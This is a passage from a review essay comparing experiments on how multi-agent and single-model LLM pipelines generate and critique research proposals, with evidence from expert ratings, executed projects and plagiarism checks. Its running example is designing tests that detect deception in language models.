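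The model that judged the proposals had also written them, and the human experts in the study compared only diversity. The study scored quality for different kinds of group, not for different patterns of communication, so the scores can't show whether blind writing makes proposals better or worse.

*Beyond Brainstorming* (Chen, Tong and colleagues, 2025), an earlier study by the same research group, focused on quality. It compared a single DeepSeek-V3 agent that reflected on its own ideas with groups of three agents that talked from the start. The topics came from the same conference, and the main judge was Qwen3-32B, another language model.

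| Who wrote the proposal | Overall quality |
|---|---|
| One agent | 7.75 |
| Three agents without a leader | 8.21 |
| Three agents with a leader | 8.32 |
| Mixed seniority | 8.48 |
| Specialists from different fields | 8.52 |
| First-year PhD students | 7.73 |

Two graduate students also compared 40 pairs of proposals without knowing how the agents had produced them, and the group's proposal won 87.5% of the comparisons. More discussion brought little improvement. With three agents, extending the discussion from 5 rounds to 12 raised novelty from 7.90 to 8.27 but lowered workability from 7.70 to 7.59. Adding a fourth or fifth agent made almost no difference.

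These results favour discussion, but the single agent may have had an unfair handicap. In *Diversity Collapse*, the prompt for agents working alone asks for a proposal with "narrower perspectives, untested assumptions". It also instructs the agent to acknowledge in every section that it worked alone, for example by noting that a debate among several agents could improve the idea. The prompt for groups describes their knowledge as more comprehensive. If *Beyond Brainstorming* used the same prompts, the single agent was partly following instructions to write a worse proposal, and its disclaimers may have let the human judges identify which proposal it wrote.

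The experiment also made the mistake of comparing three agents with one. Research on human brainstorming corrects this by comparing a group with a nominal group, which is the same number of people working alone, with their ideas pooled. A fairer test would have three agents write separate proposals, with no mention of limitations, and let a judge choose the best.

The students' low score in *Diversity Collapse* may likewise reflect the instruction in their prompt not to write beyond their experience level. Both studies therefore show what happens when a model plays an inexperienced researcher, but provide little evidence about how inexperience affects a group.

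### Keeping the drafts apart

If merging causes the loss of variety, what happens after the blind round matters as much as the round itself. Jiang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Final Outcomes*, tested this with five GPT-4o-mini agents that discussed 40 short news cases. The agents considered the causes of each event, its consequences, the likely reactions, and the possible responses. For each of these questions, they first wrote independently and then went through three more stages, which varied with the method:

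- In free discussion, the agents read all the earlier responses and reply as they like.
- In the nominal group technique, they share their ideas anonymously, discuss them, and privately write a synthesis.
- In Delphi, a moderator compiles anonymous feedback and each agent revises its answer privately. Policy Delphi does the same with arguments for and against each position.
- In brainwriting, each agent receives one anonymous text, develops it and passes it on.

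The researchers used language models to split the agents' texts into single claims and count the distinct ones. They ran each structured method with its usual extra instructions, such as protecting minority views or looking for risks, and also with little more than its basic structure.

| Method | Full method: first stage | Full method: last stage | Basic structure: first stage | Basic structure: last stage |
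|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free discussion | – | – | 15.6 | 10.8 |
| Nominal group technique | 14.7 | 10.4 | 12.4 | 8.0 |
| Delphi | 14.1 | 14.6 | 12.3 | 8.6 |
| Policy Delphi | 18.6 | 12.2 | 13.3 | 8.1 |
| Brainwriting | 14.9 | 17.6 | 12.4 | 14.0 |

Free discussion and the full nominal technique both lost about 30% of their distinct claims, although both began with independent writing. Part of the nominal technique's loss comes from its rule that agents discuss the ideas from the first stage instead of adding new ones. Free discussion had no such rule but lost about as much. Brainwriting was the only method that gained claims in both versions. Its agents still read one another's work, but each saw only one line of ideas at a time, so they had no shared transcript to converge on.

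Extra instructions helped too, and Delphi kept its range only with them. The number of distinct claims is a crude measure for research proposals, though, because adding an unlikely consequence to a news story raises the count as much as adding a useful one. Jiang and colleagues also used a single, fairly weak model, and their agents explained events instead of designing experiments.

A system can also avoid a merged answer by ending with a list of ideas. In *The Virtual Roundtable*, Dorn, Khan and Mumford (2026) describe a system of this kind that they built at Meta. Thirteen personas, including a busy parent and an accessibility advocate, first discussed uses for smart glasses without submitting any ideas. Each could then submit up to two ideas, and voting began only after all the ideas were in. If an idea closely resembled an earlier one, the system counted it as a vote for the earlier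 idea.

This design postpones selection, but the ideas aren't independent because every persona has heard the discussion before submitting any. The idea with the most votes, a mode that processes data on the glasses to protect privacy, came from a persona who had proposed using the cloud until others objected. The criticism seems to have improved that idea, but the study is a demonstration without a comparison group, so it can't show whether writing first would have produced a better or more varied list.

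*Innovating with Generative AI* (De Freitas, Israeli and colleagues, 2026) recommends that human teams using AI write down ideas privately, then pool them anonymously, and only then review them in a structured group discussion. A pipeline of agents could follow the same order. Each agent would write its deception tests alone, ideally with each agent running on a different model, and the software would remove near-duplicates and keep the rest as separate proposals. Other agents could then comment on one proposal at a time, without having to combine the probe, the two-language test and the police interview into one project.

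## When criticism reaches the generator: phased prompts and revision loops

A system can give the generator criticism after it has written a whole list of proposals, after each draft, or before it writes anything, by putting lessons from earlier failures in the prompt. The experiments on human groups mostly varied whether people could criticise, so they provide little evidence about timing. Researchers have built AI systems of all three kinds but have usually tested each one against a different baseline.

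### Exploring before applying the requirements

The simplest way to defer evaluation needs only one model and one prompt. *Divergent-Convergent Thinking in Large Language Models for Creative Problem Generation* (Nguyen and Singla, 2025) proposed CreativeDC, which tells a model to explore first and apply the requirements afterwards. The method borrows the psychologist J. P. Guilford's distinction between divergent thinking, the search for many possible answers, and convergent thinking, which settles on one. The model had to write Python exercises for students. Each exercise needed a theme, such as cooking, and had to be solvable with a single programming concept, such as loops.

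In the first phase of the prompt, the model lists wildly different objects and situations related to the theme and ignores the programming concept. In the second, it picks one and turns it into an exercise that uses only the required concept. If that one doesn't work, the model may go back and try another.

A revised version of *Enhancing Diversity of LLM-Generated Educational Tasks* (Nguyen, Tschiatschek and Singla, 2026) gives an example. Asked about cooking, the model listed 15 items, including a recipe book that erases itself unless someone sings to it and a stew that the cook must stir at prime-numbered intervals to keep it from turning bitter. The model chose the stew and asked students to calculate its bitterness after a given number of minutes. The second phase wasn't very strict, since the model's notes show that it allowed a basic "if" statement in an exercise that was supposed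 to need only loops.

A researcher looking for deception tests might use a similar prompt, first asking for situations in which people say something other than what they know, such as poker games, customs inspections and witness interviews. The researcher would then ask for a test that works on a language model.

Nguyen and colleagues had the model Qwen3-235B-A22B write 50 exercises for each of 20 combinations of theme and concept. They compared CreativeDC with an ordinary prompt and with one that added "Think step by step". Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, checked whether each exercise was usable, meaning valid, comprehensible and relevant, partly by writing a solution and running it against the exercise's tests. Three programming tutors also sorted some exercises into clusters, rated a few and compared pairs for novelty.

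| Measure | "Think step by step" | CreativeDC |
|---|---|---|
| Vendi score of the usable exercises (out of 50) | About 8 | About 12 |
| Clusters found by the tutors among the usable exercises | About 9 | About 16 |
| Validity, from 0 to 1 | 0.78 | 1.00 |
| Comprehensibility, from 0 to 1 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| Interest, from 0 to 1 | 0.50 | 0.81 |
| Share of pairs in which the tutors found it more novel | 3% | 97% |

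Unusable exercises don't explain the gain in diversity, because counting all 50 exercises instead of only the usable ones raised CreativeDC's Vendi score by only about one point. The evidence on validity and comprehensibility is thin, since Nguyen and colleagues had each tutor rate only three exercises per method. The novelty result is much harder to attribute to chance.

The step-by-step prompt did no better than the ordinary one, so extra reasoning alone doesn't explain the improvement. But CreativeDC changed more than the order of work. Its first phase also includes a request for "unusual, surprising, unconventional, and diverse ideas", which the other two prompts lack. This could matter a lot, because in the IDEAFix experiments, Carichon and colleagues found that simple instructions to think outside the box raised novelty more than elaborate creativity methods such as SCAMPER, a checklist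 of ways to modify an existing thing. Adding the same request to the ordinary prompt would show how much the phases contribute.

The separation was also incomplete. Both phases and the full task were in one prompt, so the required concept was already in the model's context when it was instructed to ignore that concept. A stricter version would make two requests and mention only the theme in the first.

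Research problems may be harder to divide this way. Cooking and loops are unrelated, so a model loses little by ignoring loops for a while. But the two-language deception test depends on the fact that one can ask a language model the same question in two languages. A prompt that postponed all facts about models could lose that idea.

CreativeDC postpones selection and the requirements, but nobody comments on the ideas; the model keeps one and drops the rest. For future work, Nguyen and colleagues suggest repeating the two phases in a loop, which would let the result of one attempt influence the next.

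### What happens when a draft gets comments

Ueda and colleagues tested such loops on research proposals, using ten configurations and seven AI topics, including safety, bias, factuality and coding. GPT-4o-mini wrote 20 batches of five ideas for each combination of topic and configuration, or 7,000 ideas in all.

To measure quality, they had GPT-4 choose between proposals from each configuration and proposals from the version with one self-critique, in a ten-round tournament. The last column of the table shows the share of the ten best proposals that came from each configuration. A share of 0.50 means the configuration did as well as the version with one self-critique.

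| Configuration | Non-duplicate ratio | Share of the top ten |
|---|---|---|
| No critique | 0.69 | Not tested |
| One self-critique | 0.77 | Baseline |
| Two rounds of self-critique | 0.80 | 0.49 |
| Three rounds | 0.85 | 0.52 |
| Four rounds | 0.86 | 0.48 |
| Two critics in parallel | 0.78 | 0.42 |
| Three critics in parallel | 0.80 | 0.41 |
| Four critics in parallel | 0.79 | 0.44 |
| Specialist critic | 0.76 | 0.55 |
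| Specialist proposer | 0.81 | 0.45 |

Without critique, 69% of ideas were distinct. The share rose to 77% when the model critiqued its first draft once and to 86% with four rounds of critique. This suggests that criticism doesn't always make a model's ideas more alike. But critique always came after a batch of five ideas was complete, so these results don't show how criticism affects ideas the model has yet to write.

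The prompts may help explain the rise. The critic had to look mainly for missing details, such as datasets, metrics and example prompts, and for anything a student couldn't finish in two months. Added details can make the embeddings of two proposals less similar without changing the underlying idea, for example if two proposals for the same probe name different datasets.

But the revision instructions also let the model replace an idea if the critique showed it was fundamentally flawed. Replacing one of two similar probes with a two-language test would be a real gain in diversity. Sorting the ideas by their central method before and after revision could show whether such replacements happened.

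The loops also used more computation. Four rounds take nine calls to the model per batch, one to write the ideas and two per round to criticise and revise them. Without critique, the same number of calls could have produced 900 ideas per topic instead of 100, and only 10% of those would have to be distinct to exceed the 86 distinct ideas from the four-round loop. A fair comparison would match the amount of text rather than the number of calls, because a critique is shorter than a batch of ideas. Even so, the higher ratio doesn't show that critique is the most compute-efficient way to get more distinct ideas.

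The evidence on quality is weaker still. Every comparison used one self-critique as the baseline, so the study can't show whether proposals are better with critique than without it. Extra rounds made no clear difference, and all three configurations with parallel critics did slightly worse than a single self-critique.

The specialist critic, with a background such as physics or psychology, got the best preference score, a share of 0.55. That is about 38 or 39 of the 70 top places across the seven topics, compared with the 35 expected if the configurations were equally good. Chance alone would often produce a gap of four. Ueda and colleagues conclude that more varied critics make proposals more feasible, but the judge gave only an overall preference and did not rate feasibility separately.

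The specialist proposer increased diversity from 0.77 to 0.81, while the specialist critic left it about the same. This fits the finding that personas give sessions different starting points. A physicist proposing deception tests starts somewhere new, but when critiquing someone else's probe will mostly just improve it.

### Comments without the other agents' revisions

Agents that comment on one another's work can improve their drafts but may also start to copy one another. In *LLM Review*, Li, Song and colleagues (2026) tried to get the improvement without the copying. Three agents with different personas each wrote a science-fiction story of about 300 words, commented on the others' drafts, and revised their own stories without seeing anyone else's revision.

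They compared this arrangement with a single agent, a teacher who advises several students, a debate, and an open discussion. In the main experiment, the small model Llama-3.2-3B wrote stories for 100 prompts, and GPT-4o scored them from 0 to 5 on five criteria, including speculative logic and character depth.

| Arrangement | Average score on the five criteria | Distance from classic science fiction |
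|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 3.54 | 0.345 |
| Teacher and students | 3.64 | 0.393 |
| Debate | 3.74 | 0.424 |
| Open discussion | 3.84 | 0.435 |
| Comments with private revision | 4.00 | 0.441 |

Private revision scored best on both measures, but it barely beat open discussion on novelty. Most of the improvement over the single agent also appeared when the agents saw everything. The single agent wrote only once, while the groups worked for three rounds. The debate is the closest comparison because its agents also criticised one another's drafts, but they had no personas.

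Li and colleagues present private revision as a way to stop stories from becoming alike. But the distance in the table compares each story with about a thousand classic novels, so it measures novelty, not how much the three agents' stories differed from one another. The agents had also read one another's first drafts to comment on them, which is already enough to cause fixation. A stricter version for research proposals could send each draft to critics who write no proposals of their own.

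### Imagining and judging in separate phases

Several creativity methods for people put imagining and judging in separate phases. *Structured Creativity Methods for Multi-Agent LLMs* (2026), a workshop paper at the machine learning conference ICML, compared two of these methods with brainwriting.

The Disney method, named after Walt Disney's way of working, has people adopt three roles in turn. A dreamer imagines without limits, a realist plans how to carry out the dream, and a critic looks for problems. The British Design Council's Double Diamond has four phases. Designers explore a problem broadly, narrow it to a clear definition, develop many solutions, and narrow those to one they can deliver. Brainwriting, in which people pass their ideas on for others to develop, usually has no phase for judging.

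The researchers ran each method with four separate copies of a model and also with a single model playing all the roles. They added two baselines and used three models to do five practical creative tasks. Five model judges rated the results for originality and usefulness, giving 600 ratings in total.

Brainwriting with separate copies of a model got the highest ratings for originality, and a single model simulating brainwriting achieved about 70% of the gain. The Disney method and the Double Diamond did not significantly improve originality. Usefulness did not differ significantly between any conditions.

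The Disney method and the Double Diamond both let a model imagine before it judges, but neither helped, so that order is not enough by itself. The paper attributes brainwriting's success to each contribution building on earlier ones. Brainwriting was also the only method that increased the number of distinct claims in both versions of the experiment on news cases, which makes its success more credible.

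Alternatively, the dreamer may have produced very original ideas that the realist and the critic then made more ordinary, and the judges saw only the final versions. Brainwriting had no critic to do this. If this explanation is right, separate phases protect ideas while the generator is writing them but not afterwards, and a designer should save the dreamer's list before the critic sees it. The experiment can't distinguish the two explanations without scores for the ideas at each phase.

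The study was also fairly small. Its 600 ratings cover 15 results per condition, each rated by five judges, so it could have missed a modest benefit of the Disney method. It shows that separate phases don't reliably make a model's ideas more original, though they may still help in some designs.

### Google's Co-Scientist

Complete research systems mix these arrangements. Gottweis, Weng and colleagues (2025), in *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist*, describe a system from Google that proposes hypotheses, mainly in biomedicine. Google DeepMind (2026) announced in May 2026 that *Nature* had published the research. A scientist enters a research goal, and several agents based on the model Gemini 2.0 work on it:

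1. Generation. An agent searches the literature and proposes hypotheses. One of its strategies is to simulate a debate among experts over several turns and keep the refined hypothesis that comes out of it.
2. Reflection. A reviewing agent quickly discards hypotheses that are flawed or already known, then examines the rest with the help of web searches. In its most thorough kind of review, it breaks a hypothesis into assumptions and checks each one separately.
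3. Ranking. Hypotheses compete in pairs for an Elo rating, a score borrowed from chess that rises with each win and falls with each loss. New hypotheses start at 1200. The agent compares the top-ranked ones through debates of several turns and the others through a single comparison.
4. Evolution. An agent takes the leading hypotheses and writes new ones by fixing, simplifying or combining them, or by deliberately moving away from them.

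Another agent groups similar hypotheses, and a "meta-review" agent summarises recurring criticisms and adds them to the other agents' prompts. If reviewers keep asking whether proposed drugs for a brain disease can get from the blood into the brain, later reviewers' prompts will include that question.

These steps run continuously and overlap, so criticism begins while the system is still generating hypotheses. It enters during the simulated debates, before a hypothesis reaches the reviewer, and through the meta-review, before later hypotheses are generated. Ranking also guides revision, since its results determine which hypotheses the evolution agent works on.

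Co-Scientist has two safeguards against harmful criticism. First, the evolution agent adds new hypotheses without changing or deleting the old ones, so a bad revision has to beat the original in the tournament. In the loops that Ueda and colleagues tested, the revision replaced the draft. Second, the generation agent uses the meta-review selectively, to avoid fitting its ideas too closely to earlier criticism.

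When Gottweis and colleagues tested what several of the agents contribute, the evolution agent raised the average quality of hypotheses from 4.7 to 5.6 by the system's own automated scoring. This is evidence that revision helps, but the agent also does more literature searches and combines ideas, so the gain isn't due to criticism alone.

The test of the reflection agent kept the critic and removed only its access to web search. On ideas that scientists had already published, the critic gave an average novelty score of 6.1 out of 10 without search and 2.4 with it. This matters for anyone building a critic, because one that can't search the literature may praise old ideas as new. But the test doesn't show what would happen to the hypotheses without a critic. The test of the meta-review agent has the same limitation, because it measured the accuracy of the reviews, not the quality of the hypotheses.

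In tests of the whole system across 203 research goals, the ratings of the best hypotheses kept rising as the system spent more time. However, the system's own ranking agent assigns those ratings, and the system further develops the hypotheses that this agent rates highly.

For 11 of the goals, experts ranked Co-Scientist's output against that of three language models without such a structure. Its average rank of 2.36, where 1 is best and 4 is worst, was the best of the four, but ranking at random would give an average of 2.5.

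Laboratory tests also provide some evidence. Cancer specialists picked five existing drugs from the system's top 30 suggestions for treating a form of leukaemia, and three inhibited leukaemia cells. When the researchers asked for drugs with no earlier laboratory evidence against the disease, specialists picked three, and one inhibited leukaemia cells. These are real successes, but specialists chose which drugs to test, and nobody tested drugs from a version of the system without critics.

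### Removing the critic

*Deep Ideation* (Zhao, Lin and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to the comparison that is missing for Co-Scientist. It uses about 100,000 papers from ten AI conferences to build a network that links keywords appearing in the same paper. The system starts with a few keywords, looks at how earlier papers connected them to others, adds a promising one and writes a proposal.

A critic then comments on the proposal's novelty and feasibility. The critic is Qwen3-8B, a small model that Zhao and colleagues trained on data derived from public reviews of real papers. Once the keyword set is full, the system uses this feedback to decide whether to swap a keyword or rewrite the proposal. It also records all its earlier attempts and their evaluations.

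Zhao and colleagues removed either the critic or the final stage, in which the system swaps keywords and rewrites. Five language models scored the resulting proposals.

| Version | Novelty | Feasibility | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 3.76 | 3.88 | 3.82 |
| Without the final stage | 3.66 | 3.76 | 3.71 |
| Without the critic | 3.54 | 3.63 | 3.59 |

The critic seems to help with both novelty and feasibility. A drop of 0.23 is fairly large, given that accepted conference papers averaged 3.81 on the same scale and the best competing system averaged 3.47. Removing the critic also did more harm than removing the final stage. Rewriting without feedback may be worse than stopping early, since nothing identifies which keyword is causing the problem.

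This is the most direct evidence here that critique improves a model's research proposals, but it has limits. Although 54 researchers rated the full system, the published comparison without the critic uses only scores from language models. A critic trained on reviews may also teach the system to write what reviewers like, which would raise a model judge's scores whether or not the research would work. Zhao and colleagues also didn't measure diversity, and a critic could raise all the scores in the table by steering every proposal towards the same fashionable topic.

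The test also doesn't measure the effect of timing, because the critic always comments between one version and the next. Two other systems from 2026 show the range of timings designers now use, but don't compare them. *EvoScientist* (2026) keeps a memory of directions that worked or failed in earlier projects and retrieves the most relevant ones before proposing anything. It then proposes, reviews and refines ideas along several branches, and ranks them in an Elo tournament. The memory works like criticism that arrives before the idea. It could keep the system from repeating a failed probe, but it could also steer the system away from a better one.

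Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Enhancing Research Idea Generation through Combinatorial Innovation and Multi-Agent Iterative Search Strategies*, modelled a team of agents on an existing paper's authors. Each agent evaluates, criticises and refines ideas from its own perspective while the system keeps searching the literature. The ideas were more diverse and novel than those of competing systems, another sign that critique and diversity are compatible. But the repeated searches also gave the agents new material, so critique may have contributed little to the improvement.

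### An experiment on timing

None of these studies changes only the timing of the comments while keeping the model, the critic and the amount of computation the same. Such an experiment wouldn't be hard to run. Suppose a generator must write 20 deception tests, and each session allows 60 model calls.

| Condition | What the generator does | Calls |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate critique | Writes one test, receives comments and revises it, then writes the next with all of this in view | 20 to write, 20 to criticise, 20 to revise |
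| Deferred critique | Writes all 20 tests, then receives comments on each and revises it | 20 to write, 20 to criticise, 20 to revise |
| Rewriting without comments | Writes all 20 tests, then rewrites each one twice | 20 to write, 40 to rewrite |
| No critique | Keeps writing new tests | 60 to write |

The critic would have the same instructions in the first two conditions, and every session would end with the same judge picking ten tests. Comparing immediate with deferred critique would show the effect of timing. Rewriting without comments would show whether critique adds anything to a second attempt, and the last condition would show whether the calls would be better used to generate more ideas. The experimenters should also match the total amount of text across conditions, because 15 critiques would make the generator's context much longer.

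The most informative data would be the first drafts of tests 2 to 20. Under immediate critique, the generator writes each draft after reading comments on the earlier tests, while under deferred critique it has read only the tests themselves. If criticism makes the generator cautious, its first drafts should become safer and more alike as comments accumulate. If it learns from criticism, its first drafts should avoid mistakes that earlier comments pointed out. For example, after reading that translation errors can look like lies, it might include a control in its next test without being asked.

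Both could happen at once, which is why the experiment needs separate scores for diversity, novelty and feasibility. Researchers who don't know which condition a test came from should score novelty and feasibility, since model judges have produced nearly all the evidence on quality so far. For diversity, they could sort the tests by central method as well as comparing embeddings, so that an added dataset doesn't count as a new idea. The comparison would need many sessions on several topics. Each session should count as one case, because the tests within it influence one another.

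Unlike GPT-4o-mini, many newer models reason at length before they answer, and they may propose, criticise and drop several ideas in that reasoning. A session labelled "no critique" could therefore contain a lot of critique. The experimenters would have to read the reasoning as well as the answers, or run the same conditions on a model with its reasoning switched off.

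## Novelty and feasibility of AI research ideas, before and after testing

Most of the evidence so far on the quality of AI research proposals comes from model judges, but Si and colleagues asked human experts to evaluate the ideas from their 2024 pipeline. The pipeline generated ideas first and selected among them later. The researchers didn't test a version that selected earlier, so the study can't show whether this order helped.

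### How experts rated the proposals

The researchers recruited 49 specialists in natural language processing (NLP), the branch of AI that deals with human language, and paid each of them $300 to write one research idea within ten days. The five best ideas earned another $1,000. Every idea had to be about prompting (improving a model's answers by changing the text it receives) and fit one of seven topics, such as safety, coding or factuality. For each human idea, the pipeline supplied one on the same topic.

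Polished writing can make an idea look better than it is, so Si and colleagues controlled the style. People and the model filled in the same template, with sections for the problem, motivation, method, step-by-step plan and fallback plan. A language model then rewrote all the proposals in one style, and a researcher checked that this hadn't changed the content of the human ideas. In a small test, experts tried to tell the rewritten AI ideas from the human ones and were right half the time, no better than guessing. The AI proposals were still about 30% longer than the human ones.

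Seventy-nine specialists then wrote 298 reviews without knowing where the ideas came from. They rated human ideas, the AI ideas that the pipeline had ranked highest, and AI ideas that a researcher had picked by hand from the pipeline's output.

| Average rating, from 1 to 10 | Human ideas | AI ideas, ranked by the pipeline | AI ideas, picked by a researcher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.84 | 5.64 | 5.81 |
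| Excitement | 4.55 | 5.19 | 5.46 |
| Feasibility | 6.61 | 6.34 | 6.44 |
| Expected effectiveness | 5.13 | 5.47 | 5.55 |
| Overall | 4.68 | 4.85 | 5.34 |

Reviewers rated both sets of AI ideas as significantly more novel than the human ideas, whether the analysis treated each review, each idea or each reviewer as one data point. They rated the AI ideas as slightly less feasible, but this difference was not significant in any analysis.

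Reviewers' ratings of novelty and feasibility were almost unrelated, with a correlation of −0.07, so more novel ideas were not rated as much harder to carry out. A bigger concern is that feasibility mattered little to the reviewers' overall scores, which had a correlation of only 0.10 with feasibility, compared with 0.73 with novelty and 0.85 with excitement. Choosing proposals by overall score would therefore mostly favor exciting ideas, whether or not they were practical.

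In their written comments, reviewers complained of many practical problems in the AI proposals, including vague implementation steps, unsuitable datasets and the omission of obvious comparisons. One proposal called for fine-tuning BLOOM, a model with 176 billion parameters, even though the prompt included an instruction to consider feasibility. Human ideas tended to be more practical but were often small changes to existing methods.

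The human ideas probably weren't the specialists' best. Of the 49 writers, 37 came up with a new idea for the study, and on average the writers placed their idea in the top 43% of their past ideas. The reviewers also often disagreed. When Si and colleagues used half of the reviewers to identify the best and worst ideas, the other half agreed only 56% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The average difference in novelty is fairly solid, but the rating of any single idea isn't very informative.

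### What changed when researchers carried out the ideas

In *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) had researchers execute some of these ideas as real projects, so that the ideas could be judged by their results. They randomly assigned each of 43 researchers an idea on a topic the researcher had chosen. Nineteen got a human idea and 24 got an AI idea, and nobody knew which kind they had. They could change details of the experiments but not the proposed method. Each had three months to write the code, run the experiments and write a short paper, which took 103 hours on average. Another 58 experts then reviewed the projects blind.

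| Average rating, from 1 to 10 | Human ideas: before | After | Change | AI ideas: before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | −0.01 | 5.78 | 4.73 | −1.05 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | +0.08 | 5.65 | 3.90 | −1.76 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | −0.05 | 6.00 | 4.13 | −1.88 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | −0.63 | 5.38 | 3.41 | −1.98 |

The AI ideas' scores fell significantly more than the human ideas' scores on all four measures. The AI ideas went from leading on every measure to trailing after execution, but none of the final differences is significant when each idea counts as one case. When each review counts separately, the human lead is significant for excitement, effectiveness and the overall score, but not for novelty. However, several reviews of one project aren't independent evidence about AI ideas in general. The study therefore shows that the AI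 ideas lost their lead, but it doesn't show that the human ideas were better.

Poor execution probably doesn't explain the drop. Reviewers gave both kinds of project nearly the same scores for code quality and for faithfulness to the original idea. However, people working on AI ideas spent an average of 94 hours, compared with 113 hours for human ideas, so less effort may have contributed a little.

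Reviewers' ratings of the written proposals also poorly predicted the ratings after execution. The correlation between the two was weak in most cases. For the excitement of AI ideas it was moderately negative, so the AI proposals that reviewers found most exciting tended to become the less exciting projects.

The reviewers' comments help to explain this. Reviewers of a proposal often assumed that the method would work and judged how interesting it would be if it did. With results, reviewers could see, for example, that an elaborate method called "Empathetic Cascading Networks" barely improved on simply prompting a model to be empathetic. They also noticed missing comparisons with stronger methods, measures that didn't match those in earlier work, and high computing requirements. A careful reader could have found some of these flaws in the proposals, but could not have known how large an improvement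 a method would bring.

### An idea that needed native speakers

An AI idea called "Sociolinguistic Role-Play Prompting" shows how a practical detail can undermine a promising proposal. It proposed recruiting native speakers of several languages and cultural experts to rate a model's answers. This plan was a major reason for the idea's high excitement scores, and one reviewer thought the analysis "could be a major contribution of this work".

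The person who carried out the idea replaced the native speakers, who had made the proposal attractive, with a language model to save time and money. After execution, a reviewer objected that without human ratings it was hard to tell whether the answers suited each culture better or the model judge was responding to something else in the text.

A simple calculation could have revealed the problem in advance. If the study needed three native speakers for each of five languages, and each speaker rated 400 answers, they would have to make 6,000 ratings. At one rating a minute, that is 100 hours of work, about as long as participants spent on a whole project. A critic could give this estimate to the generator, which could then cut the plan to two languages and 100 answers per speaker, or ten hours of work. A judge that used the estimate only to select ideas would reject the proposal. Neither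 time estimate would show whether role-play prompts improve a model's answers.

The same thing could happen to the two-language deception test if native speakers had to check every translation. But such problems explain only a small part of the drop in scores. Participants replaced human ratings with automatic ones in six of the 24 AI projects and in none of the human projects. When Si and colleagues left those six out, the AI ideas' scores still fell significantly more than the human ideas' scores.

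### Did the reviewers miss earlier work?

The AI ideas lost a full point for novelty after testing, which is odd because whether an idea is new shouldn't depend on whether it works. Disappointing results may have influenced the reviewers' opinions, or some of the ideas may never have been new and the first reviewers hadn't noticed.

In *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, Gupta and Pruthi (2025) asked 13 experts to assume that AI-generated research documents were plagiarised and to search for the sources. The 50 documents were 36 new proposals from a smaller run of the 2024 pipeline, four proposals that Si and colleagues had published as examples, and ten papers by The AI Scientist. The experts scored each document from 1 (completely original) to 5 (a one-to-one match with the method in one or two earlier papers). A score of 4 meant that a significant part of the method combined two or three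 earlier works.

Gupta and Pruthi counted scores of 4 and 5 as plagiarism and emailed the earlier papers' authors to check. These authors confirmed 12 of the 50 cases, or 24%. The share rises to 36% if it includes claims that nobody could confirm because the authors didn't reply. The confirmed cases include two of the four examples from the 2024 study.

One of these was "Semantic Resonance Uncertainty Quantification", a way to estimate how confident a model is by comparing several lines of reasoning. Reviewers in the 2024 study gave it an average overall score of 6, well above the average for AI ideas. Gupta and Pruthi matched each part of its method to a 2023 paper, *Generating with Confidence*, whose authors agreed that the methods were the same. The proposal used new names for the parts, such as "resonance graph" for the paper's weighted adjacency matrix, a table of how strongly items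 are connected.

The pipeline had searched for similar papers and still let this proposal through. To find out why, Gupta and Pruthi had GPT-4o disguise 480 existing papers as new proposals. Claude 3.5 Sonnet recognised 89% of the copies when given the original paper, but only 51% when it had to search for the original. Novelty checks therefore seem to fail mainly because they don't find the right paper, rather than because the model can't recognise the resemblance.

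The 24% figure is less informative about how AI compares with people. The experts were looking for plagiarism, and in four cases researchers who had written the earlier papers lowered an expert's score by two points or more. More importantly, nobody searched as suspiciously for the sources of human proposals. Reviewers in the 2024 study had described some of those proposals as small variations on known methods, so a similar search might have found plenty of overlap. Still, the study shows that an expert can give a good rating to an idea that already exists.

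Saraogi, Singhee and Kumar (2026), in *Evaluating Novelty in AI-Generated Research Plans Using Multi-Workflow LLM Pipelines*, replied that more elaborate systems might avoid the problem. Six experts rated proposals from five workflows from 0 to 5. A workflow modelled on Google's Co-Scientist and one based on Gemini 3 Pro both averaged 4.17 for novelty, while a workflow that only criticised and revised its own drafts averaged 2.17. Feasibility was mediocre for all five workflows, at 2.5 to 3.0.

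This doesn't answer Gupta and Pruthi, because Saraogi and colleagues ran no plagiarism check. They asked experts how novel the proposals seemed, and that kind of judgement had missed the copied method. Each average also comes from only six ratings. On the other side, *LLMs, Reasoning and Plagiarism* (2026) argues that models can be expected to reproduce published ideas in new words, without credit, because of how they generate text. This prediction rests on evidence that models reproduce their training text, and the paper doesn't measure how often they copy research ideas.

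### Have newer models closed the gap?

All the AI ideas in the execution study came from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The newer studies here include blind reviews of proposals by newer models, but none has people carry out human and AI ideas side by side.

Zhong, Xu and colleagues (*IdeaTaste*, 2026) gave six models the literature of four research areas through 2025 and had them write more than 90,000 proposals. Eleven experienced reviewers then rated 96 of these proposals and 96 papers from 2026 without knowing which was which.

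| Average rating, converted to a scale from 0 to 100 | 2026 papers | AI proposals |
|---|---|---|
| Presentation | 62.5 | 58.2 |
| Contribution | 54.0 | 45.3 |
| Soundness | 49.8 | 38.5 |
| Feasibility | 75.4 | 63.8 |
| Expected success | 70.7 | 50.4 |

The AI proposals came closest to the papers on presentation and were furthest behind on whether they would work. Proposals from DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the best model in the reviews, beat the papers on presentation, contribution and soundness, but even they were about 8 points behind on feasibility and 9 on expected success.

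These results don't show that AI ideas have become worse since 2024, when reviewers expected them to be at least as effective as human ideas. The human ideas in the earlier study were mostly new and untested, whereas the 2026 papers describe completed projects, and researchers tend to drop failing projects before publication. The blinding was also imperfect, since reviewers labelled 86% of the AI proposals as AI-generated, compared with 39% of the papers. Several of the six models are small, cheap versions, so the strongest current models may do better.

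The evidence on variety is mixed. Zhong and colleagues split each idea into parts, such as the problem, the approach and the research plan, and measured how much of it did not appear in similar ideas from the same set. For machine learning systems, the 2026 papers scored 85 out of 100. The model K2 Horizon scored 49 when it chose its own topics and 83 when each session got a different one, which fits the evidence that sessions need different starting points. The comparison favors the model, though, because it had only 300 proposals, and each of the 5,188 papers had far more chances to resemble another.

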